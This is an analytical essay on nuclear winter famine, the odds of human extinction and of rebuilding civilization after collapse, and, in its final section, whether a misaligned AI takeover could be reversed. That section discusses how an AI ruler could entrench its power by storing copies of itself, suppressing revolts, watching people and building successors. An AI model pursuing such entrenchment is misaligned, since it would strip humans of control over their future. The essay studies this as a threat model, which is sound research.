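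Continued trade is probably the weakest assumption. Several governments banned food exports during far smaller shocks: the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the aftermath of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Rivers and colleagues themselves expect most food trade to stop unless countries agree in advance to maintain it.

Even without export bans, there might be little food to trade. In Jehn and colleagues' model, each country's exports shrink in proportion to its harvest. With 37 million tonnes of soot, most countries lose between half and all of their food imports, because the United States, Canada and Russia are large exporters and among the places that cool the most. Australia becomes the last major wheat exporter. Rice exports fall less, since India stays fairly warm and uses less fertilizer than most exporters. With 150 million tonnes of soot, most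 countries import almost no food. The model can't add new trade routes, so it leaves out possibilities such as a tropical country starting to export potatoes. Rivers and colleagues make the opposite error by treating the trading world as a single pool of food, which assumes that food moves too freely.

Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, estimate that growing different crops in different places could roughly double world food production in the worst years. Rivers and colleagues had previously assumed that moving crops would raise yields by only about half, from 11 to 17 per cent of normal in the coldest year.

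*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment to grow staple crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions. Wheat, potato and canola produced usable harvests in indoor chambers set to tropical conditions. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which no crop model had predicted. So the experiment supports the plan for the tropics and suggests that estimates for cooler countries are too optimistic.

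Poor harvests would also outlast any food store. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) found that maize production would fall by 80 per cent after the largest war, even if farmers planted faster-growing varieties, and that harvests would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Damage from ultraviolet light would peak 6 to 8 years after the war, as temperatures were recovering.

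Rivers and colleagues have shown that famine on the scale of Xia's worst case is physically avoidable. But their full result requires cooperation that governments have not managed in much smaller crises. If a severe nuclear winter came with today's level of preparation, billions of people would probably die.

### Places that could feed themselves

Human survival depends more on what happens in the best-placed countries than on the average outcome. Australia and New Zealand stand out in most of these studies because they are far from the likely targets, lie in the less affected hemisphere and grow more food than they eat. Boyd and Wilson concluded in 2023 that some islands could withstand many of the effects of nuclear winter.

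Food is only part of the problem. Later work by the two researchers and their colleagues examines what else an island would lose if ships stopped coming, including imported fuel for tractors and, in New Zealand's case, most medicines. Xia's team also expects refugees from Asia and elsewhere to head for Australia and New Zealand, and enough of them could use up the food surplus. An island that ran out of fuel and medicine might lose much of its industry and many of its people, but some would probably survive, because people farmed and fished on islands long before they had diesel.

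### From collapse to extinction

The famine studies estimate how many people would die, but not what would happen to the survivors. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has worked on recovery from global catastrophes, examined whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. Rodriguez assumed that a catastrophe had already killed a given share of humanity and caused civilizational collapse, the worldwide failure of government and of industrial food, water and power systems.

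| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war that also involves biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that the first catastrophe, such as a pandemic, would cause a collapse. One reader replied that a collapse hardly makes sense, because the surviving half of the population could run the better half of the farms, wells and power plants, and would have twice the stocks per person. Another thought industry would collapse anyway because fear of infection would keep workers at home.

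If a collapse did happen, survivors would at first live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. Its main value is that it gives people time to learn to farm, fish and find clean water. The fewer people survive, the longer it lasts. For four billion survivors, Rodriguez estimated several months to a year. In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), the estimate was much lower, with supermarket food lasting less than a week and grain a week or two. For 800 million survivors of a nuclear war, the essay's estimate is between one year and a decade or more, assuming the war destroys 55 per cent of supplies. For 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest goods would last 50 years if they didn't spoil, so spoilage would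 set the limit.

Many survivors would already know how to farm. Between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of them to have the skills and tools to continue without industry, if the climate allows. This kind of farming could perhaps support up to three billion people in a normal climate, while hunting and gathering could support only about ten million.

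Rodriguez expects violence over the remaining food. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, and in Hiroshima trains were running again within about two days of the bomb. But victims of ordinary disasters can expect outside help, and after a worldwide collapse there would be none. Rodriguez thinks most of the fighting would stop once the survivors were few enough to live on what they had. Several readers found this too hopeful, since people also fight out of revenge or because they fear the other side will strike first. Still, conventional fighting among hundreds of millions of scattered people is very unlikely to kill them all.

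Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and violence in a nuclear winter. The range is wide because there is little evidence. Rodriguez describes the essay as a first step and reports spending two to three hours on the question of farming in a nuclear winter.

### How few survivors would be too few

Humanity could recover its numbers from a very small group. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would face a higher risk of inherited disease but might still survive. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Some genetic diseases are more common among them, but their numbers grew quickly.

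So 800,000 survivors would be plenty if they were together. If they had scattered into 80,000 bands of ten, each band would need to find others within a generation. Rodriguez calculated that if the bands were spread evenly over the land, each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Groups of 100 would have to search an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Mountains and seas would make the search harder, but survivors would tend to meet at rivers, along roads and in the ruins of cities where they went for supplies. The greater danger is that they might avoid one another for decades for fear of disease.

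Droughts, epidemics and storms would kill more people over the following decades, and Rodriguez expects the 800,000 to shrink to tens of thousands. (One sentence in the essay calls extinction "fairly likely" in this case, but that is evidently a slip, because the summary and the conclusion have "fairly unlikely".)

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, ignoring any damage to the climate or infrastructure. Parfit's hypothetical war, which kills 99 per cent of people, would leave about 80 million survivors, a thousand times the upper figure. Xia's worst-case famine would leave more than a billion.

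### The arithmetic of scattered groups

To show how pessimistic a person would have to be to expect extinction, Rodriguez imagines eight million survivors living in 800 groups of 10,000. Suppose that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. Humanity goes extinct only if all 800 do. If their fates are independent, the probability of that is

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99^800 ≈ 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. Even if nearly every group fails, somebody almost certainly survives.

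The result depends on the number of groups as much as on the number of people. If the same eight million people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the probability of extinction would be 0.99^80, or 45 per cent. With eight groups of a million, it would be 92 per cent. Rodriguez replies that 99 per cent is far too high for groups of that size, because a few hundred survivors out of a million would be enough for the group to survive.

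A bigger weakness is the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of something that kills every group, such as a winter too long and cold for farming anywhere. Each group's overall chance of dying out can still be 99 per cent if its odds of survival are slightly better when no such event occurs. The probability of extinction is then just over 5 per cent, more than 150 times the original answer.

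In a more extreme example, somebody thinks it equally likely that nobody can survive anywhere after the war and that each group has a 2 per cent chance of surviving. Each group again has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, but the probability of extinction is about 50 per cent.

Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked by something such as the cold, or the shock and distrust that all survivors might share. Refuges could also link their fates, because if everyone left alive had gathered in one part of Australia, a single epidemic or another nuclear attack could reach them all. The case against extinction therefore depends mainly on whether anything could kill people everywhere, and much less on how well a typical group would do.

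### What could reach everyone

In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) accepts that a nuclear war might kill billions and set civilization back by centuries, but sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth".

Part of the argument is historical. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s the public feared that fallout would spread over the whole planet, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, but scientists found that it was more limited. Later the main fear was the loss of the ozone layer, and since the 1980s it has been nuclear winter. Scouras thinks few scientists now see nuclear winter as a threat of extinction.

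The physical evidence mostly supports Scouras. Rodriguez cites models in which the nuclear winter after an American-Russian war cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere and the equator by only 5 to 10°C. An older study found that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. The American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that megatonnage, which would mean roughly 7.5 per cent of the land if fallout rises in proportion. That land could be home to a great many people, and melting nuclear reactors would contaminate more, but large areas far from any target or reactor would stay habitable.

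However, nuclear weapons had existed for nearly forty years before anyone published calculations of nuclear winter, so there may be other effects that nobody has thought of. Researchers are still finding smaller ones, and in 2026 a team showed that the ground could freeze deep enough to break water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere. There is little modern work on ecosystems, although one analysis found that a nuclear war would greatly increase the number of species at risk of extinction, and another found that the oceans might settle into a different state. Most climate simulations stop after 15 or 20 years. But an unknown effect would have to be severe and worldwide to kill everyone, and humans live in more climates and eat more kinds of food than almost any other large animal. That makes extinction unlikely, but it doesn't justify Scouras's certainty.

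Biological weapons released in the same war are a more serious worry, because an engineered disease might spread to refuges that cold and fallout could not reach. This is why Rodriguez included them in the case with 800,000 survivors. A disease would spread less easily once planes and ships had stopped, and isolated groups might escape it. But refugees could carry it to the islands best able to grow food, and survivors without hospitals or laboratories would have little defence.

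One reader of Rodriguez's essay thought most of the extinction risk lies in future wars fought with millions of nuclear weapons instead of thousands, large stocks of varied biological weapons, and swarms of drones that hunt down survivors. With today's nuclear weapons alone, direct extinction looks very unlikely, even after a severe nuclear winter.

The researcher Jeffrey Ladish has argued for the same conclusion, but only for present arsenals and for deaths that follow fairly directly from the war. Critics worried that readers would take the conclusion to mean that nuclear war hardly matters for the long-term future. Ladish agreed that the total existential risk remains poorly understood, because people could survive the war and the famine and still never regain what they had lost.

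## Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial civilization

How much survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild would depend on whether any industrial country still functioned. If one did, its engineers could repair what had broken and eventually sell machines to survivors elsewhere. If none did, people would have to rebuild industry starting from farming villages, or at worst from hunting and gathering, perhaps long after everyone who had run a power station had died.

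### Damaged industry or none at all

The milder case looks more likely, because Australia and New Zealand are far from most targets and could probably still feed themselves. The philosopher William MacAskill calculates in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* that Australian farms produce about six times as many calories as Australians eat, and New Zealand's about four times as many as New Zealanders eat. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews, Toby Ord finds it very hard to see how a nuclear war could end civilization everywhere. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people without causing even a regional collapse.

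Ord considers civilization lost only if people live as they did 15,000 years ago, so a world of medieval farms would still count as civilization. He accepts that a smaller setback, such as the loss of industry, might matter more overall because it is more likely.

Modern countries also depend on trade far more than medieval ones did. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of a book by Kemp, notes that a region that grew one crop for the rest of an empire was in serious trouble once long-distance trade ended. Australia, which has surplus wheat but depends on imported fuel, could be in a similar position. Its factories might run at a fraction of their old output for decades. But it would still have engineers, libraries and some working plants, and other countries could learn from it. Florian Jehn points out in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) that China cut the share of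 its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in fifty years, using technology that other countries already had.

Population could return fairly quickly too. Rodriguez calculated that a world that had lost 90 per cent of its people would regain them in about a century if its population grew by 2.2 per cent a year, the record rate of the 1960s. At 1 per cent a year it would take about 240 years. So if some industry survives, population and technology would probably recover in a few generations or a few centuries.

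Past collapses are an uncertain guide to whether survivors could rebuild. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes an analysis of hundreds of pre-modern states, which found that their risk of ending rose steeply over their first two centuries. Ord considers such figures almost irrelevant because they concern single states or dynasties whose neighbours carried on. Resilience's *Inspirational Collapses?* (2026) argues that the historical record is too patchy and too dependent on local circumstances for reliable forecasts, and that it is more useful for historians to study how some societies softened their decline.

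### Farming many times, industry once

Rodriguez examined the harder case, in which survivors have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering, in a rough draft about technological stagnation from 2019 and 2020. Rodriguez posted the draft in 2022 with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

After the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago and the climate became warm and stable, farming began independently in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years. Rodriguez therefore expects farming to return within years wherever the climate allows.

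Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That doesn't prove industrialization needed rare luck, since it spread so quickly through a connected world that nobody else had time to invent it. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, came close. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and educated inventors. MacAskill adds that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were still far from industrializing.

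Rodriguez estimated this by assuming that, once people farm, industry has the same small chance of starting each year. If Britain industrialized about when one should expect, industry starts an average of 10,000 years after farming, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain was lucky, and industry would have started that early in only one history in ten, the average is about 90,000 years and the range extends to 280,000.

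Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked. They could melt down scrap metal instead of smelting ore, and copy tools that once took generations to perfect. The first precise metal screw threads, for example, took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. They would also have books. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 libraries in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The countries on MacAskill's stricter list have at least 230,000. Most books would rot, but some 80,000 libraries are in countries with very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

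Books and ruins don't always preserve a skill. Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't recover it until 1824, though the Pantheon was standing in Rome the whole time. Small groups also tend to lose skills, because they have few teachers and few pupils who surpass their teachers. Rodriguez expects survivors to lose skills this way at first, then regain them as the population grows.

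Rodriguez guessed how much each difference would speed up or slow down the return of industry, compared with the first time:

| Difference from the first time | Speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Used-up resources and leftover materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
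| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing the average waiting times by these totals gives 100 to 3,700 years if Britain's timing was typical, and 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was lucky. The actual wait could be longer than even 33,000 years, because that figure is based on an average.

The largest multiplier has the least evidence. Rodriguez argues that religions and political institutions have often outlasted tools and technologies, and that people who already understood the scientific method would have got through the Middle Ages much faster, but calls this view very speculative. Without this multiplier, the total ranges from about 0.5 to 9 times, so recovery could be slower than the first time.

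Jehn reached a similar answer from historical data. Going from foraging to settled farming typically took about 2,000 years where conditions were good. Developing a complex pre-industrial state typically took about 2,500 more, and industrializing about 500. The total is roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Complex pre-industrial states arose independently in several places, including China, Europe and the Americas, so Jehn considers it fairly likely that they would arise again, but is much less sure about industrialization.

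Several readers of Rodriguez's draft thought even a few thousand years was too long an estimate. One estimated about 200 years from hunting and gathering to industry, because survivors, unlike the first inventors, would know what was possible. A ruler who knows that aeroplanes can exist has a strong reason to pay people to build one. This argument seems right as long as the knowledge lasts, and it gives good reason to doubt the longest estimates. But such a fast recovery would also depend on survivors having spare food for engineers and accessible sources of energy.

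### The race against extinction

Rodriguez next asked whether people would die out from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, before they had rebuilt. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery takes T years, the chance of lasting that long is

exp(−T ÷ 870,000)

This comes to 99.99 per cent for 100 years and 96.3 per cent for 33,000 years. Rodriguez gives the range as 97 to 99.99 per cent, with a slip in the lower figure that makes almost no difference. That figure fits a recovery time of 30,000 years, which is 90,000 divided by 3, whereas 33,000 comes from dividing by the unrounded multiplier of 2.7.

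The choice of extinction rate matters far more. The record of *Homo sapiens* is shorter than that of the whole genus, and shows only that the natural extinction risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. If the risk were that high, the chance of surviving 33,000 years would be 9 per cent. Rodriguez gives 32 per cent for this case, apparently because recovery in that calculation can come at any time, after 30,000 years on average, and an early recovery leaves less time for a disaster.

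Human-made risks could be much higher than natural ones. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, uses three rates for the yearly chance that people bring down their own civilization. The lower two, 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, roughly add up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The highest, 1.6 per cent, comes mainly from Arepo's reading of near misses in the Cold War. Putting these rates into the same formula changes the answer completely:

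| Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,700 years | 33,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural) | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 1 in 14,000 (natural, upper limit) | 99% | 93% | 77% | 9% |
| 0.1% (human-made) | 90% | 37% | 2% | about 0 |
| 0.3% (human-made) | 74% | 5% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1.6% (human-made) | 20% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The last three rows are too pessimistic for most of the rebuilding period, because people without industry can't make nuclear weapons or engineer viruses, though one reader of Rodriguez's draft wondered whether survivors might get old warheads working. The rows also show the chance of avoiding another collapse, not extinction, and people might survive another collapse.

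A fairer calculation has two stages. Suppose people spend 3,700 years rebuilding under the lower natural risk, then a century with dangerous technology at a risk of 0.3 per cent a year. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.996 × 0.74, or about 74 per cent, and nearly all the risk falls in the last hundred years.

### Coal and heat

Survivors would have much less easily accessible coal, oil and metal ore than people had in 1750. In the 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, the scientist Lewis Dartnell asked whether a society without easily mined coal would ever get to test steam engines. The first steam engines wasted a great deal of fuel, but engineers learned from them much of what they needed to build better ones.

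Survivors would find electricity easier to produce than industrial heat. Rodriguez describes a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms. But making steel, brick and cement requires intense heat, most of which now comes from fossil fuels.

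Plenty of coal remains for now. MacAskill reports that the world's surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than people got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Dartnell agrees that much of the remaining coal would be fairly easy to dig up, and explains that the essay was about a collapse one or two centuries from now, or survivors who lived too far from a mine. Oil would be much harder to get, but the remaining coal makes the objection weaker for a war in the next few decades than for a later war or a second collapse.

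Charcoal could replace some of the coal. Brazil already uses it to make some of its steel, and after a great loss of life, forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. But as the population recovered, people would need that land for food again. England had this problem by the Elizabethan age, when it had cut down the forests near its towns and wood prices were rising.

A commenter on Rodriguez's draft worried that expensive energy and minerals could prevent reindustrialization permanently, not just delay it. Output might never grow faster than population, so each gain would go into feeding more people instead of making anyone richer, as it did for most of history.

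In an extended note that Arepo quotes, MacAskill personally estimates that the chance of recovery from such a catastrophe is at least 95 per cent with today's resources, and less than 90 per cent if the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone. There is very little evidence on the question, and Ord describes views that range from a 99.9 per cent chance of recovery to a 10 per cent chance.

### A hotter planet

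By 2022, Rodriguez thought stagnation was somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, mostly because of climate change. Nuclear winter would pass within a couple of decades, but extreme warming from carbon dioxide would last much longer, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If farming became much harder than it was for the first farmers, stagnation might last for millennia.

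MacAskill's notes are more reassuring. They cite a finding by the UN's climate panel that five degrees of local warming has almost no effect on yields in temperate regions. Major crops die at between 40 and 50°C, and North America, Europe and China would stay below those limits even with fifteen degrees of warming. The environmental writer Mark Lynas is far more pessimistic about modern society, and puts the chance of its collapse at 60 per cent with four degrees of warming and 90 per cent with five. But he thinks people could still grow crops in places such as Alaska with six degrees of warming. MacAskill and Lynas could both be right about the survivors, because the remaining farmland might feed millions of people even if it could not feed billions.

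Harvests can still be poor at temperatures below those that kill wheat, and early farming seems to have needed a stable climate as well as a warm one. The New York Times (2024) reported on a study of ancient populations in which one crash, in the Near East about 8,200 years ago, took more than 2,000 years to reverse. The historian John Haldon, who was not involved in the study, was struck by how many of the declines coincided with changes in climate. According to Jehn, most of the declines in the study lasted only 100 to 500 years.

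A war in the near future would cut emissions along with industry, so the extreme warming that worries Rodriguez would occur only if people first burned much more fossil fuel. Like the shortage of coal, this warming is mainly a danger if civilization collapses later. Survivors who rebuilt with the remaining coal would also add to the warming.

### Collapsing again

Survivors who rebuilt industry would also regain the power to destroy it. Arepo argues that people who study recovery mostly stop at the return of technology, and so miss most of the danger. Arepo defines success as spreading to other stars, since a civilization that did so could long outlast the Earth. A civilization must first survive a "time of perils", which starts when it gains the means to cause its own collapse, as the present one did in 1945.

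If the yearly risk of collapse is r and the dangerous period lasts N years, the chance of success is

(1 − r)^N

Each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. The next one has to rely on resources that are harder to reach, so its technology advances more slowly and its dangerous period lasts longer. Arepo calls this effect friction. With a friction of 4, a successor takes four times as long to get through the dangerous period.

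In one of Arepo's cases, the dangerous period lasts 155 years, of which the present civilization has already survived 80. The table gives the chance of success on that assumption, with a column added for a successor that faces no friction:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Present civilization | Successor, no friction | Friction 1.4 | Friction 4 | Friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 86% | 80% | 54% | 8% |
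| 0.3% | 80% | 63% | 52% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 1.6% | 30% | 8% | 3% | under 0.1% | about 0 |

A successor civilization does worse even without friction, because it has to live through the first 80 years again. With a risk of 0.3 per cent and a friction of 1.4, repeating those years accounts for more of the drop than used-up resources do.

Arepo finds friction extremely hard to estimate, even to within a factor of ten, and depending on its value the results range from a moderate loss to near certain failure. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that a successor might industrialize as easily as the present civilization did, or more easily, because of all the refined material left behind. Arepo replies that this material is available only once and doesn't last. Much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years. If people recycled it once a decade and lost 5 per cent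 each time, half would be gone in 130 years.

Michael Dickens objected in a comment on the essay that the apple tree parable shows why regaining technology would be hard, but not why a civilization that had regained it would still be at a disadvantage, since people who had rebuilt the tall ladders could reach the high apples. Arepo conceded the point about the parable but not about the model. Another commenter suggested that a society with fewer resources might have to become more sustainable, which could lower its yearly risk.

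The table also gives each successor only one attempt. With a risk of 0.3 per cent and a friction of 1.4 at every collapse, three successors in a row would have chances of 52, 39 and 27 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds would be about 79 per cent, provided that some people survive each collapse and recover. With a friction of 4, later attempts add almost nothing to the first successor's 16 per cent.

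MacAskill gives a different reason to expect a second collapse. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent probability that the chance of collapse in a century is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent probability that it is 40 per cent. A collapse would raise the probability of the higher figure to 82 per cent. The expected chance of another collapse would then be about 33 per cent, up from about 5 per cent before the first. The first collapse would have revealed this danger without causing it. Greaves's measure counts only what a catastrophe causes, so this increase does not belong in the war's permanent-loss fraction.

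The loss from a war should include the resources it made harder to reach and the need to survive the dangerous years again. With a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent and a friction of 1.4, a collapse lowers the chance of success from 80 to 52 per cent if each civilization gets one attempt, a loss of about 35 per cent. This loss applies only if the war ends industry everywhere. If one great-power war in five did that (an invented figure), the average loss from this cause would be about 7 per cent, not counting any damage to people's values.

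## Whether an AI takeover could be undone

Survivors of a nuclear war would face cold, hunger, lost skills and perhaps a shortage of coal, but none of these would deliberately obstruct recovery. After a misaligned AI takeover, the AI would have a reason to stop people from regaining control, and it might be very good at doing so.

Repeated attempts at recovery would help less after an AI takeover than after a nuclear war. Hundreds of scattered groups could fail to rebuild after a war, and civilization would still return if one succeeded. Under a hostile AI, a group that made progress would attract attention, and each failed revolt would show the AI a weakness to fix. Time would also help the survivors of a war, because soot falls out of the stratosphere within a couple of decades whatever anybody does, whereas an AI can spend those decades making itself harder to remove.

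The argument's second premise is that humanity would probably never reverse a takeover. Few governments have lasted more than two or three centuries, which is some reason to doubt this. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI rule could last far longer.

### How AI could make a regime last

They treat lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, after which far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. They are mainly concerned with the lock-in of values, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

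Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because whether a change is possible depends on who would be making it. An AI ruler might be able to give up power but never want to. The people under it would then have no more chance of changing their future than if the ruler were unable to give up power.

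They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is a claim about what is technically possible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it. Part of their case is that the usual reasons why regimes end might no longer apply:

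| Why regimes have ended | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world power has no foreign enemies |
| Leaders age and die | Soviet policy shifted when new leaders took over | AI systems don't age, and backups can replace them |
| New technology spreads new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power can limit technology, or may eventually exhaust it |
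| Supporters rebel or stand aside | Armies join coups | AI soldiers and police can share the ruler's goals |

The second row may matter less than people expect. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, immortality would do little to prolong the rule of a dictator who still had foreign enemies and disloyal generals.

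To last, an institution must first preserve an understanding of its purpose. People who write a constitution leave only a text, so later readers have to guess what they would have thought about new cases. An AI institution could store whole minds and consult them. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

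Digital storage can also correct its own errors. Suppose that each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between two checks, and a computer restores the digit by majority vote. With three copies, the vote fails if at least two of them go wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With nine copies, the chance is about 1 in 80 million. Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and engineers have more efficient methods than simple copying. The calculation does assume that the errors are independent, like the earlier one about scattered groups of survivors. A meteor that hits one data centre can destroy every copy inside it. But if the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

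Error correction can't stop an AI system's goals from changing as it learns, but an institution could prevent this by regularly resetting its AI systems to an earlier state that it had already tested. For a difficult decision, it could start up many copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. Other copies could supervise the systems that had learned the most, or test them in simulated emergencies. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could ban it or, in the extreme case, stop all philosophy and technological progress.

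The AI would also have to control everyone who did not share its goals. Finnveden and colleagues consider the most expensive method, a separate AI watcher for every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people all year would have cost about $700 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the bill could be anywhere from $2 trillion to nearly $120 trillion, which is cheap only at the lower end. But a ruler with overwhelming force would not need to watch everyone all the time. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space that it didn't control.

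Natural disasters would threaten AI less than they threaten people. Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A civilization that faced that risk for a million years would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. But asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by darkening the sky and ruining harvests, as a nuclear winter would. AI systems that ran on nuclear power would need neither sunlight nor crops, and germs could not infect them.

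Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and control solid, but they are less certain about their argument that AI systems could be kept loyal. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, since it could survive by letting nothing change. To last a trillion years, it would have to leave Earth, and it might meet an alien civilization as strong as itself. It would also eventually run out of usable energy. Leaving aliens aside, they think such a regime is more likely than not to be possible.

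The argument assumes that one institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and that its goals give it a reason to stay dominant. The institution could start without all the technology it needs for permanent rule. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

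Whether this works depends on how fast the danger shrinks. Suppose that a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and that each later period is twice as long as the one before. If every period carries the same 10 per cent risk, the risk per year keeps falling, but the ruler has only a 35 per cent chance of keeping power through the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and that chance falls towards zero as more periods pass. If the risk per period halves each time, the ruler's chance of keeping power never drops below about 81 per cent.

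### A misaligned ruler

In this argument, institutions are stable because people have learned to build AI systems that reliably share a chosen goal. A misaligned takeover would result from a failure to learn this, and Finnveden and colleagues explicitly leave open whether stable institutions would be possible afterwards.

Much of the argument also applies to a misaligned AI, which could copy and store itself as easily as a loyal one and would be just as safe from famine and disease. The difficulty would be finding helpers it could trust. It could use copies of itself, but they would have a reason to fight one another if each cared about its own survival or reward. Finnveden and colleagues raise the same worry about digital copies of human brains.

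Building a smarter successor would be riskier. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that the first AI systems to help people with alignment would face a problem much like the one people face now. So would a misaligned AI that wanted a successor with its own goals. The essay's reason for optimism would also apply to that AI, since ten thousand digital researchers working at ten times human speed could do more in a few months than the whole field has done so far.

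An AI that had already taken over would have no competitors left, so it could also use slow, resource-intensive safety methods or decide never to build anything smarter. Finnveden and colleagues think human-level AI is enough for lock-in, so the AI would not necessarily lose power by stopping at that level.

A careless AI might build a successor that overthrew it, but that wouldn't help people unless the successor happened to favour them. A conquered people can likewise live under several dynasties without ever governing itself. The second premise requires only that people never regain control, so it would still be true if the ruling AI's values changed many times or another AI replaced it.

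### Hanson and Barnett on lasting rule

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality gives a ruler lasting power or lasting values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), he notes that firms, cities and nations can also live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots" as it gets older. Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book could lead to permanent rule, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else combined. He considers this unlikely. Even if it happened, he expects Earth's ruler to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

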